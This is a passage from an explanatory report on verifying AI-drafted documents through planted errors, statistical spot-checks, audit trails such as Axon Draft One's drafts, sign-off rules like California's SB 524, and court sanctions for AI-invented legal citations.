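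It is less clear whether planting images makes screeners better at finding real weapons. There is good reason to expect it to, because planted images give screeners regular feedback and make weapons appear more often, and people tend to miss things that seldom appear. Screeners' detection rate for planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so many could have stayed in use for a long time. The study also had no comparison group that worked without planted images.

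The feedback could also do harm. If almost every weapon a screener sees is a planted one, they may assume a bag is safe when the software reports that it planted nothing. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason. An officer using Draft One might make a similar mistake and assume a report is accurate once the software accepts it.

### Estimating the errors left behind

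Planted errors can also give an estimate of how many real errors reviewers missed. If reviewers find real and planted errors equally often, then

estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ detection rate for planted errors

Suppose a clinic plants 20 errors in a batch of notes. The reviewer finds 12 of them, a detection rate of 60%, and also finds nine real errors. The estimated number of real errors is 9 ÷ 0.60 = 15, so about six remain.

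Twenty planted errors are too few to estimate a reviewer's detection rate precisely. A reviewer who finds 12 of the 20 could have a true rate from about 39% to 78% (95% confidence interval). If the reviewer also found nine real errors, between about three and 14 could remain. The actual uncertainty is larger, because chance also affected how many real errors the reviewer found.

The estimate is also accurate only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If the reviewer finds real errors only half as often as planted ones, the detection rate for real errors is 30%, and 21 remain undetected.

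| Assumption | Detection rate for real errors | Estimated real errors | Left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors are as easy to find as planted ones | 60% | 15 | 6 |
| The same, at the low end of the interval | 39% | 23 | 14 |
| The same, at the high end of the interval | 78% | 12 | 3 |
| The reviewer finds real errors half as often | 30% | 30 | 21 |

Planting more errors helps only with the first problem. If the reviewer found 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 69%, but the real errors could still be twice as hard to find. A difference that large is realistic, since the experts in *EduPanel* caught bigger planted errors almost twice as often as smaller ones.

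Very obvious planted errors make the estimate of missed real errors useless. If officers removed all 20 planted squirrels, their detection rate would be 100%, and the formula would estimate that no real errors remained, no matter how many wrong surnames were still in the reports. To find out how hard the real errors are to catch, someone has to look for them in a sample of approved drafts.

### What counts as finding an error

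A reviewer can reject a faulty document for the wrong reason. Ren, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (October 2026) with three people who had worked in loan processing or underwriting. Each received a package of 42 to 47 documents, such as bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents had altered every document by replacing the real owner's name, address and identifying numbers with those of an invented applicant. This left mismatches between some of the new numbers, and the researchers knowingly kept them in.

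The reviewers did not know that the documents were forged. They had to judge each one and explain any concerns, and the researchers compared those concerns with the originals.

| Verdict | Number | Rested on an actual alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 115 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 15 | 12 |
| Insufficient information | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 132 | 14 (10.6%) |

Only 12 of the 15 "suspicious" verdicts rested on an alteration, so counting all 15 as detections would overstate the reviewers' success. The other three concerned a large transfer, an empty account and oddly small amounts on a tax form, all of which were in the genuine documents. The reviewers also thought some savings statements looked cropped or edited, but the originals looked the same. Those verdicts counted as correct only because the reviewers had also noticed mismatched account numbers.

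One reviewer later reported mislabelling some files and changed 18 verdicts from "suspicious" to "clear". Without that correction, a simple count would have given 33 detections.

Every file was forged, so the study could not measure false alarms. A fair test would include documents that nobody has altered.

Reviewers can also remove a planted error by accident. A clinician who deletes a paragraph to shorten a note might remove "cetirizine" without noticing that it was the wrong drug. Software that checks only whether the word is gone would count this as a detection. A better check would count a detection only if the reviewer restored the right drug or said what was wrong with the old one.

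Detection rates also differed greatly by type of error. Reviewers raised a valid concern in 9 of 23 cases (39%) where numbers within a single document did not match, but in 5 of 78 (6%) where the mismatch was only between documents. They raised none about the 31 documents without a mismatch. Different kinds of document had different kinds of mismatch, which may explain some of the difference. But the results suggest that an organisation could get very different detection rates from the same reviewers by planting different errors.

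The study had only three reviewers, each of whom saw different documents, so it is weak evidence about loan staff in general. Ren and colleagues also disclose a connection to Scam.ai, a company that sells fraud-detection products. The study is useful here mainly because it shows why the reasons for a verdict matter.

### Keeping planted errors out of the record

The most serious risk is that a planted error ends up in a real document. A patient could get a tablet instead of a skin cream because a clinic was testing its staff. Axon reduces this risk by using errors that nobody would believe and blocking the report until they are gone. But the block depends on the software working properly, and a bug has already let officers bypass Draft One's safeguards.

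If a planted error is believable, restoring the original wording may not be enough, because the reviewer may have changed other parts of the draft to fit the error. For example, if the software changed "Cetraben" to "cetirizine", a clinician who believed the error might add a warning about drowsiness, and the warning would remain after the software restored the original name. The clinician should therefore see the planted error and approve the note again before it is released.

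A clinic could plant the most dangerous errors, such as wrong insulin doses, in practice notes instead of live ones. Clinicians might be more careful with practice notes, though, because they would know they were being tested.

### Reviewers who learn to spot the test

Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like and search only for those. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) examined this risk at an airport. When 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, 34% seemed unrealistic in some way. Some weapons appeared to pass through other objects, and others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to look for these oddities, they could score well on planted weapons and miss real ones.

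Planted errors in text can leave similar clues. If software changes "Cetraben", a skin cream, to "cetirizine", a tablet, but leaves "apply twice a day", the clinician can see that something is wrong without remembering what the patient said.

The best reply to this objection is to plant copies of errors that reviewers or auditors have found in real drafts, and to change them regularly. Some should be omissions, which Draft One's added sentences cannot test for. To plant an omission, the software would remove something the patient said, such as an allergy, from the draft and record whether the clinician put it back.

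### Resentment and fair scores

People may resent being treated as careless, especially if the test affects their jobs. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect too few of the planted images to retrain and pass a test before returning to screening. Buser and colleagues add that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

Scores like these need a lot of data to be fair. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, as long as the images were not too easy. For scores with consequences, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which means at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Reaching that took an average of 214 images.

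A clinician who reviews 20 notes a day, 3% of which contain a planted error, would see 0.6 planted errors a day. The clinician would need about 167 working days to see 100 of them and 357 to see 214. The figures for written drafts could be different, but a clinic couldn't judge a clinician on a month of results.

Twenty clinicians together would see 100 planted errors in nine working days, enough for a useful estimate of the clinic as a whole. Using the results this way should also cause less resentment, because nobody's job depends on a handful of misses. The clinic can tell clinicians in advance that some notes will contain planted errors. If this makes them check more carefully, that is a benefit, but the results will then be a less reliable guide to how they work without the test.

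### Training on notes with planted errors

Medical students could practise finding and correcting planted errors without risk to patients. Raka and colleagues propose that students take part in a simulated visit while an AI scribe listens, then correct a note containing planted omissions, inaccuracies and invented details. The first exercises would each contain one type of error and give students a known reference to check against. Later ones would be subtler or more complex. For each type of error, teachers would score students on how many they found and how accurately they corrected them.

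Later in training, students would also rate their confidence in their review before learning how many errors they had caught. This could especially help people who read a fluent note, find nothing wrong and conclude that they have checked it well.

Raka and colleagues looked for AI teaching at 25 leading American medical schools and found no curriculum that explicitly covered AI scribes. The training they propose is untested, and they say it needs trials comparing students who receive it with students who don't. Ideally, those trials would follow the students into ordinary clinical work. A student who knows that a practice note contains errors will probably search harder than a busy doctor whose last ten notes were fine, so some practice notes should contain no errors.

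## Spot-checks after approval

In a spot-check, someone closely examines a sample of documents that reviewers have already approved, to find which of the AI's own mistakes got past them. Planted errors only measure how often reviewers catch mistakes that the organisation made up. Spot-checks cover a sample because examining every document closely would mean doing the whole review again.

### How a spot-check works

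A clinic could run spot-checks like this:

1. Software picks a random sample of notes after clinicians have approved them, so nobody knows in advance which notes to be careful with.
2. An auditor who did not review the note compares it with the recording. The auditor looks for statements that nobody made and for important things that the note leaves out.
3. The auditor classifies each error by type, seriousness and origin. Either the AI made the error and the clinician missed it, or the clinician added it while editing.
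4. The clinic corrects the record and tells anyone who may have acted on the error. It then shows the clinician the faulty passage next to the relevant part of the recording.

The fourth step matters because a spot-check happens after the error has entered the record, when a patient may already have taken the wrong tablet.

The clinic also has to decide what counts as an error. Lijo suggests counting anything the person who commissioned the work would send back, such as a wrong figure or an invented citation. To compare work done with and without AI, he would have auditors examine both without knowing which work used AI.

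Serious errors should be counted separately because an overall score can hide them, as it could in the Davis pilot. *Measuring Quality in the Age of AI* (Viswanathan, 2026) gives an example from the documents that drug companies submit to get a medicine approved. An AI draft stated that a product was stable for 24 months, but the study ran for only 23. The error cuts the passage's accuracy score to 50 out of 100, yet the passage still gets 82.25 on Viswanathan's quality index, which combines six scores.

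Viswanathan, who works for a company that makes AI writing software, also recommends that reviewers agree on what each level of seriousness means and periodically have two people score the same sample.

### How many documents to check

Let p be the share of approved documents that contain an error and n the number of documents in a random sample. Each document is free of errors with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of errors with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore

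chance of finding at least one faulty document = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the first row of the worked example at the start, reviewers released 20 faulty documents out of 1,000, so p is 2%. A sample of 50 then has a 64% chance of including a faulty one. Raising that chance to 95% takes a sample of 149. If comparing a note with its recording takes 20 minutes, checking the larger sample takes about 50 hours.

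Auditors also miss errors. If they notice the error in only 60% of the faulty documents they examine, p in the formula becomes 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2%.

| Documents checked | Auditor who finds every error | Auditor who finds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 45% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |
| 149 | 95% | 83% |
| 249 | 99% | 95% |

A spot-check that finds no errors can still miss a low error rate. If 3% of approved documents were faulty, a random sample of 100 would contain no faulty documents about 5% of the time (0.97^100 = 0.048). A clean sample of 100 rules out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not 2% or 1%. If the auditor finds only 60% of the errors, it rules out only rates above about 5%.

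By the same reasoning, the organisation in the earlier example needed about 270 error-free drafts before it could stop checking. A software update could make such a result outdated.

Finding some errors doesn't give a precise error rate either. If four of 100 sampled documents are faulty, the true rate could be from about 1% to 10% (95% confidence interval).

The precision of a spot-check depends mainly on how many documents the auditor examines, and hardly at all on their share of the total. A rule such as "check 5% of notes" can therefore give a large hospital far more checks than it needs and a small clinic far too few. Under that rule, a clinician who approves 400 notes a month would have 20 of them checked. If 2% of the notes are faulty, the sample has only a 33% chance of including a faulty one, so a month in which the auditor finds no faults is weak evidence about how well that clinician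 checks notes.

### Random samples and risky passages

Regulatory writers traditionally check the whole document, not a sample. Clinical Leader's *Quality Control In Medical Writing* (2023) describes quality control as a 100% check, in which every piece of data must have a source that someone can retrieve and verify. A clinical study report can run to hundreds of pages, and AI can now draft one faster than people can check it this way.

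*The Verification Bottleneck*, a summary by the medical writers' group AMWA Northern California of a 2026 conference talk by Joshua Kim, recommends deciding which documents need a full review and which need only a spot-check. A report's ethics section is mostly standard text and carries little risk, but the clinical overview and the summary of efficacy need closer reading because they require judgement about what the data mean. Kim also recommends having different people draft and verify, and using checklists for errors typical of AI, such as misread data and wrong definitions of what a trial measured.

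Suppose 1% of a report's 150 low-risk passages and 8% of its 50 high-risk passages contain an error. The auditor has time to check 40 passages.

| | Low-risk passages checked | High-risk passages checked | Errors in the sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 30 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Weighted sample | 10 | 30 | 2.5 |

The weighted sample contains more than twice as many errors for the same work. It also makes the report look worse than it is, because 2.5 errors in 40 passages is 6.3%, while the true rate is 2.75%. To correct for this, the auditor weights each sampled passage by the number of passages it represents, which is 15 for each of the ten low-risk passages and about 1.7 for each of the 30 high-risk ones. The estimate is then right on average, but it can vary a lot between samples because a single error in a low-risk passage adds 15 errors to it.

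Weighting also depends on judging the risks correctly. If auditors never look at the ethics section, they won't discover that the AI has started to make mistakes there, and writers may learn that nobody checks it. *A risk-based monitoring approach to source data monitoring and documenting monitoring findings* describes a way round this for clinical trials. Monitors check a fixed list of important data items, then pick participants at random and check a further random set of items for each one. Critical items are more likely to be selected, but others can be too. The method would suit written reports equally well. An auditor could check every statement about dosage and serious side effects, plus a random selection of everything else.

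Software can automate some of this. Veeva, which sells software for managing clinical trial documents, lets companies give each type of document a risk level and set what percentage to check at each level. These percentages determine how much work the auditors do, but they don't show how many errors they catch.

### Making reviewers more careful

Spot-checks can be used to estimate how many errors reach the record, or to make reviewers more careful because an auditor may check any document they approve. An estimate does not require reviewers to know about the audit, but the audit will make them more careful only if they know about it and care about the result.

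No published study seems to have tested the second purpose with AI drafts. The closest evidence is the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones paid more. An audit could also give reviewers more reason to check, but the maze experiments didn't include audits.

The earlier calculation of what checking costs a reviewer shows how strong an audit would have to be. With an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 60%, a four-minute check pays for the reviewer only if a missed error costs them at least 4 ÷ (0.05 × 0.60) = 133 minutes. In the example it cost them 60, so the audit has to add another 73. If auditors notice 60% of the errors in the documents they sample, then

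added cost per missed error = share sampled × 0.60 × cost to the reviewer when an auditor finds it

| Share of documents sampled | Cost to the reviewer that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | 41 hours |
| 20% | 10 hours |
| 100% | 2 hours |

A short conversation with a supervisor takes far less than 41 hours. Many people would dislike that conversation far more than the lost time, and the calculation also leaves out professional pride. Still, it suggests that a small audit with mild consequences will not change much for a reviewer who mainly wants to save time.

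The penalty has to be so large partly because 95% of the drafts are sound, so an auditor usually finds no error even when the reviewer skipped the check. An organisation could audit the checking itself by having the software log whether the reviewer played any of the recording. If auditors could recognise every skipped check in a 5% sample, the penalty would only have to be about 44 minutes of the reviewer's time. But a reviewer can play a recording without listening to it, and one who remembers the visit well may not need to play it.

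The best-known evidence that audits change behaviour comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), in which the economist Benjamin Olken reports a randomised experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were each building a road with public money. Some villages learned in advance that government auditors would examine their project, while the others faced about a 4% chance of an audit. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost. The share of spending unaccounted for was eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit.

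Olken's experiment measured the outcome that mattered separately from the audits. But the villages went from a 4% chance of an audit to certainty, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if an organisation raised its sample from 2% to 5%. The officials were also deciding whether to misuse money, whereas a tired clinician doesn't decide to overlook a wrong drug name, so the threat of an audit may do little to prevent the mistake.

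A fair test with AI drafts would be quite simple. An organisation could randomly assign each reviewer a 0%, 5% or 20% chance of being audited and tell them what their chance is. Other people, who did not know which group each reviewer was in, would then count the errors in the same number of approved documents from each reviewer.

### The records an audit needs

An auditor needs the approved document and the source material to find the errors that got through. To find out how well the reviewer did, the auditor also needs the AI's original draft.

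Suppose an auditor examines 200 approved notes and finds four with errors. If the AI made errors in only those four, the reviewers missed them all, and the detection rate is 0%. If the AI made errors in ten notes and the reviewers fixed six, the rate is 60%. The auditor can't tell which happened from the approved notes alone, but can by comparing them with the original drafts. The comparison also shows whether a reviewer added an error.

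A log of individual changes would also record who made each one and when, which matters if a supervisor edited the text too. AMWA Northern California warns that a log detailed enough to be useful can take as long to review as the document itself, so it would help if the software highlighted the differences and stored the rest.

The organisation also needs a list of its AI-drafted documents, because it cannot take a random sample without one.

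### Draft One's missing drafts

In July 2025, EFF reported that Axon's Draft One kept neither the AI's first draft nor a log of who had written what. An officer pasted the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. Axon's records therefore didn't show whether a false statement in the finished report came from the AI or the officer.

A senior Axon product manager had explained at a roundtable that this was deliberate. "The last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches," he said, referring to police departments and prosecutors, who may have to hand over such records in court cases. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF responds that a word-processor draft has one author, whereas a Draft One report combines the work of Axon's software and an officer.

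The audit logs showed when an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement that the report was accurate or changed the settings, but they did not show edits. Many departments could not list their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that the reports were not searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required officers to include a disclosure, so it found its reports by searching for the words "Draft One". Yet Axon kept track of which reports used Draft One, and exported a list when police in Frederick, Colorado, asked for help.

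Axon has since changed the product. Its *AI Era Plan Newsletter Q3 2025* (2025) announced reports that show how many drafts each officer has generated and submitted or copied. Axon's May 2026 user guide also describes a setting that keeps the original drafts. Axon had planned to release this setting in December 2025 and presents it as a way to comply with new laws. EFF had pointed out that the old design would cause problems under California's requirement to keep first drafts.

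The setting is available only in the United States and is off by default. EFF's description therefore still fits any department that has not turned it on. Where it is on, an auditor can download the original draft and compare it with the finished report, but three gaps remain:

- Draft One does not save the versions in between, so the comparison shows what changed but not who changed it or in what order.
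- It does not store the extra details that officers speak or type before it writes the draft. If the draft mentions something that is not in the recording, the auditor can see that the officer spoke or typed some details, but not what they were. The AI may have invented the statement, or the officer may have supplied it.
- By default, people in a newly created user role can read the transcripts but cannot play the recordings. An auditor with only the transcript would miss any errors in the speech recognition.

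A department can close the third gap by changing a permission. Axon could easily close the second by saving the officer's notes with the draft.

### What the second reader should see

An auditor who sees the reviewer's verdict first may just agree with it. According to Sánchez, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it came from an AI. In a spot-check, the auditor already knows that somebody approved the document, because only approved documents are sampled.

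One solution is to give the auditor the original draft, without the reviewer's edits, rating or name. The auditor records the errors in it and only then sees the approved version. This takes longer than reading the approved text alone, but it hides which passages the reviewer considered correct.

It also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both people missed. If they work independently, then

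estimated total errors = errors the reviewer corrected × errors the auditor found ÷ errors both found

Suppose the reviewer corrected 12 errors in a batch of drafts and the auditor found ten, eight of which the reviewer had also caught. The reviewer's detection rate is then 80%, and the estimated total number of errors is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so about one is left.

If the auditor had seen the corrections first, agreed with all 12 and added one more, the formula would give 12 × 13 ÷ 12 = 13. That is the number they found between them, so the estimate would wrongly suggest that no errors were left. Even independent readers can produce an estimate that is too low if they find the same errors hard to spot. For example, both may easily overlook an allergy that the draft leaves out.

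It is still useful to show the auditor the reviewer's edits and comments at the end, because the reviewer may know something that isn't in the recording, such as what an officer saw or what a patient mentioned on the way out. An addition that looks invented may therefore be correct. The auditor should ask the reviewer about it before counting it as an error, and should keep the original finding on file so that a persuasive reviewer can't get it removed.

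## Signatures, disclosure rules and penalties

In a sign-off, the reviewer signs a statement that they have read the text and vouch for it. This makes one named person answerable for any mistake, so if an auditor later finds one, the organisation knows who approved the document.

A reviewer can sign a draft without reading it, so requiring a signature can lead to more checking only if reviewers worry about what happens when someone finds an error. In the earlier example, a four-minute check was worth the reviewer's time only if a missed error would lose them at least 133 minutes. A fine or a suspension is far worse than that, but most missed errors lead to neither. Police officers and lawyers already sign for what they write, and their experience gives some idea of how well signatures work.

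### What officers sign

The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires officers to end every Draft One report with a set statement, which EFF has published. In it, the officer acknowledges using Draft One, reviewing the report and making any necessary edits. The officer also calls the report "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events" and says, "I am willing to testify to the accuracy of this report."

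Testifying is risky for an officer who hasn't read the report, because a defence lawyer may have the body-camera recording. But this office allows Draft One only for incidents without a criminal charge, so few of these incidents are likely to go to trial.

The officer vouches that the report matches their memory, not the recording. An officer who misremembers the incident, or whose memory has changed to fit the draft, can sign in good faith without playing the recording.

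### California's SB 524

California now requires a stronger statement by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers state and local agencies that employ peace officers, according to AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, a law firm's summary. It applies when software drafts a report from body-worn or in-car camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. AGORA's *California SB 524*, an archive copy of the law, sets out four main requirements.

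| Requirement | What the law demands | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report names every AI program used and states: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." | Which sentences the AI wrote |
| Signature | The officer verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | How the officer checked the facts |
| First draft | The agency keeps the text that the AI alone produced for as long as it keeps the final report | The versions in between |
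| Audit trail | The agency records who used the AI and which footage, if any, went into the report | Whether the officer played the footage |

The signature covers the facts themselves, while the Palm Beach statement covers the officer's recollection of them. An officer signing the draft should therefore look up or delete any detail they don't remember.

The law also specifies that an AI draft is not the officer's statement. Without this rule, a defence lawyer could present the correction of an AI error as a change in the officer's story, which would give officers a reason to leave errors in drafts.

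The disclosure is meant for people who read the report later. The head of the state's public defenders' association argues in *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, a press release from the office of the law's author, Senator Jesse Arreguín, that everyone in the legal system deserves to know who wrote a police report. A defence lawyer who sees the disclosure may ask for the first draft and the footage. Officers who expect this have more reason to check the report, but nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

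California was the second state to pass such a law, after Utah, where legislators introduced a bill in 2025 to require a similar disclosure.

### Compliance so far

SB 524 sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it, and there seems to be no survey of how many comply. Having a policy is weak evidence that an agency complies, because every agency needs one. The San Diego Police Department (2025) issued an order to comply with the law and noted that the department must have a policy whether or not it uses AI.

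In July 2026, San Diego prohibited police officers from using AI to produce reports. But on 31 July, the police department asked companies for information about software that could help officers write them (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). It estimated the contract at $500,000 to $3 million and hoped that officers could respond to calls more quickly.

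Fresno's police were already using Draft One when the state passed the law, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). Draft One keeps original drafts only if a department turns that setting on, so a California department that left it off would need another way to save them.

EFF has promised to monitor compliance, but California exempts police reports from public records requests, so outsiders can't use them to get a sample. Defense lawyers will probably discover breaches one at a time, when they ask for a first draft that the department didn't keep.

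### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a better test of penalties, because lawyers have long had to sign them and judges publish the punishments. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 after lawyers cited court decisions that an AI had invented and then gave evasive answers about them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that the judge attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then briefly included its text as if it were a real case.

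Three years later, lawyers are still making the same mistake. In *Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association*, Judge Rothstein-Youakim (2026) describes a Florida lawyer whose first brief contained 31 false citations or quotations. The opposing side pointed out that two of the cases he cited had nothing to do with his argument, and he replied with a second brief that contained another 15. When the court demanded an explanation, he did not respond for more than a month. He later wrote that he had not fully appreciated that AI could invent citations.

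Most of the cases he cited were real, but they did not support what he wrote. One was about whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption, a legal protection for a person's home, but he cited it as authority on people who buy property in good faith. Such errors are harder to catch than invented cases because a search will find the case, so the reader has to open it and compare it with the brief.

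The penalties in the table come from orders that Rothstein-Youakim and Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, describe.

| Case | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, the largest amount Vaquill AI found for an American lawyer |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* | 2026 | $15,000 and the opponents' legal fees |
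| *Lnu v. Blanche* | June 2026 | $2,500 per lawyer and a six-month suspension from practising before that court |
| *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank* | August 2026 | $1,500, the opponent's fees for answering one brief, and referral to the Florida Bar |

A lawyer's false citations can hurt the client too. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* covers a New York case that the judge ended because of them. The lawyer also had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* covers a different kind of fabrication, police testimony that ChatGPT made up.

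A typical fine may be too small to make checking worthwhile on its own. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among the 158 American entries for lawyers that list a dollar amount. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours, in which the lawyer could earn $900 from other work at $300 an hour. If one AI draft in five contains an invented citation and courts catch half of them, a lawyer who never checks is fined $3,000 on one brief in ten. The fines average $300 per brief, less than the $900 of time saved. With a $15,000 fine, the average would be $1,500.

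All of these numbers are invented except the median fine. They leave out the opponents' legal fees, the embarrassment and the risk of suspension, which most lawyers probably fear more than the fine.

Judges also tend to punish lawyers less for errors they admit promptly. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. This leniency may weaken the incentive to check, because lawyers can reduce the penalty by admitting a missed error, but it also encourages them to correct the record.

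### What courts ask lawyers to certify

Some courts have asked lawyers to certify that they checked any AI-written text. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person would check any AI-drafted language against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The federal appeals court for the region considered requiring an AI certificate in all its cases but decided against it. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another federal appeals court required certification for two years, but only from the firm it had sanctioned.

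Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida represents by that signature that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers invented cases and real cases that don't support the argument, whether or not the signer used AI.

According to Rothstein-Youakim, the new wording only made an existing duty more explicit. By signing his briefs, the lawyer in *Capital Standard* had already certified that he had read them and that there were good grounds to support them. A more specific promise may remind careless lawyers what to check, but they can still sign it without checking.

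The court's order to that lawyer was much harder to satisfy without checking. It gave him four days to file a copy of every case he had cited, with the exact passage supporting each of his claims highlighted and annotated. Nobody can do that for an invented case, and if a real case didn't support his argument, the highlighted passage would show it.

Courts could ask lawyers to include highlighted passages from the cited cases with every filing. Lawyers who had read the cases would already know where the passages were, so the extra work would fall mainly on those who hadn't. Judges' staff would have more paper to handle, but they could check a few randomly chosen passages from each filing.

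### Why a rising count does not show that penalties fail

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on content invented by AI. On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184 entries, 1,492 of them American. Vaquill AI's tally of American entries involving a lawyer rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

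Signatures and fines have not eliminated the problem, but we can't tell from these figures whether it would be worse without them, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were. Entries for lawyers grew about 15-fold between 2024 and 2025. The error rate stayed the same if AI-assisted filings also grew 15-fold, and halved if they grew 30-fold.

Courts and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting false citations. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts this explanation because people haven't since discovered many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But few people have reason to check the citations in a finished lawsuit, so old errors could easily remain hidden.

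Decisions also come long after the filings. The lawyer in *Capital Standard* had filed his faulty briefs by 8 January 2026, but the court did not sanction him until August. Penalties that courts announced in between could not have deterred him.

885 of the American entries concern people who represented themselves. They have no law licence to lose, and many have probably never heard of *Mata*. Some entries record only a warning, and Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries for lawyers.

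The count can't show that penalties work, either. At the pace up to October, 2026 would end with about 460 entries for lawyers, a little over twice the 2025 total but much slower growth than the year before. Fear of sanctions could explain the slowdown, but so could slower growth in lawyers' use of AI.

Researchers could measure the error rate directly, because most court filings are public. They could take random filings from Florida before and after its rule changed, and from a state that kept its old rule, and look up every citation. This would reveal the invented cases fairly quickly. Finding real cases that don't support the arguments they're cited for would take much longer, because someone would have to read them.

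### Experiments on accountability

The most encouraging experiment is *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), which counted people's errors, unlike most of the evidence on sign-off. Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Those who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance missed fewer of the unreported problems and followed fewer of the wrong instructions.

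It also suggests that organisations should choose carefully what they hold people accountable for. If a police department has officers sign for accuracy but judges them on how quickly they return to answering calls, the signature may have little effect.

In a related experiment, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance (*Automation Bias*). Pilots who reported feeling accountable did double-check the automation more often, but the researchers found this link only in a later analysis, and more careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already have good reasons to avoid mistakes, so an experimenter could probably add little to their motivation. The same may be true of doctors, police officers and lawyers, who resemble the pilots more than they resemble the students.

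A better-known finding about signatures has been discredited. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top instead of the bottom. They based this on two laboratory experiments with 161 people in total and a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance customers. Governments around the world tried to use the idea.

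*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six studies with 5,794 people and found no effect from signing first. All five researchers who wrote the 2012 paper took part. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, later published evidence of fraud in the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021. An organisation therefore has no good reason to expect that moving the signature box to the top of an AI draft will make people more honest.

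It is less clear whether signing reduces cheating compared with not signing. One of the 2012 experiments and one of the new studies compared a signature at the bottom with no signature, and neither found a difference. But an unpublished experiment by the original team found less cheating when people signed first than when they had no statement to sign. Kristal and colleagues consider this too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

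All these studies also measured whether people lied about things they knew, such as how many puzzles they had solved. A reviewer who misses a wrong drug name isn't lying. Even if signing made people more honest, it would help only with reviewers who would otherwise lie about having checked the draft.

### Moving the blame

Critics can reasonably object that a signature makes someone responsible for an error without making the error less likely. Axon's log lends some support to this, because it records an officer's signed acknowledgement in Draft One as a "Draft One Liability Disclosure".

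When several people sign a document, they don't necessarily all check it. Rothstein-Youakim cites *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which one lawyer drafted a brief with fake cases and other lawyers signed it. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and the others $1,000 each. Each lawyer may have assumed that someone else had looked up the citations.

Sign-off could lead to less checking overall. If an organisation can blame the reviewer for every error, it has less reason to give reviewers enough time. Hopkins's opinion piece *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* gives the example of a tool that saves 10 minutes of drafting but adds 15 minutes of checking by an experienced employee. An organisation that counts only the 10 minutes saved may expect its staff to handle more documents, and they would then have to sign some without checking them.

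A signature can also make later readers less careful. Hopkins describes AI-generated court transcripts that appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although she had not transcribed or certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript instead of relying on the signature, found 39 discrepancies, and then contacted the transcriber.

The objection is strongest when the signature is the only safeguard. A signature is more useful with a spot-check, because the auditor then knows whom to ask about an error and who may need more time or training. An organisation could also make the responsibility fairer by having the manager who sets the workload sign a statement that reviewers had enough time to check.

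### Signing one version and sending another

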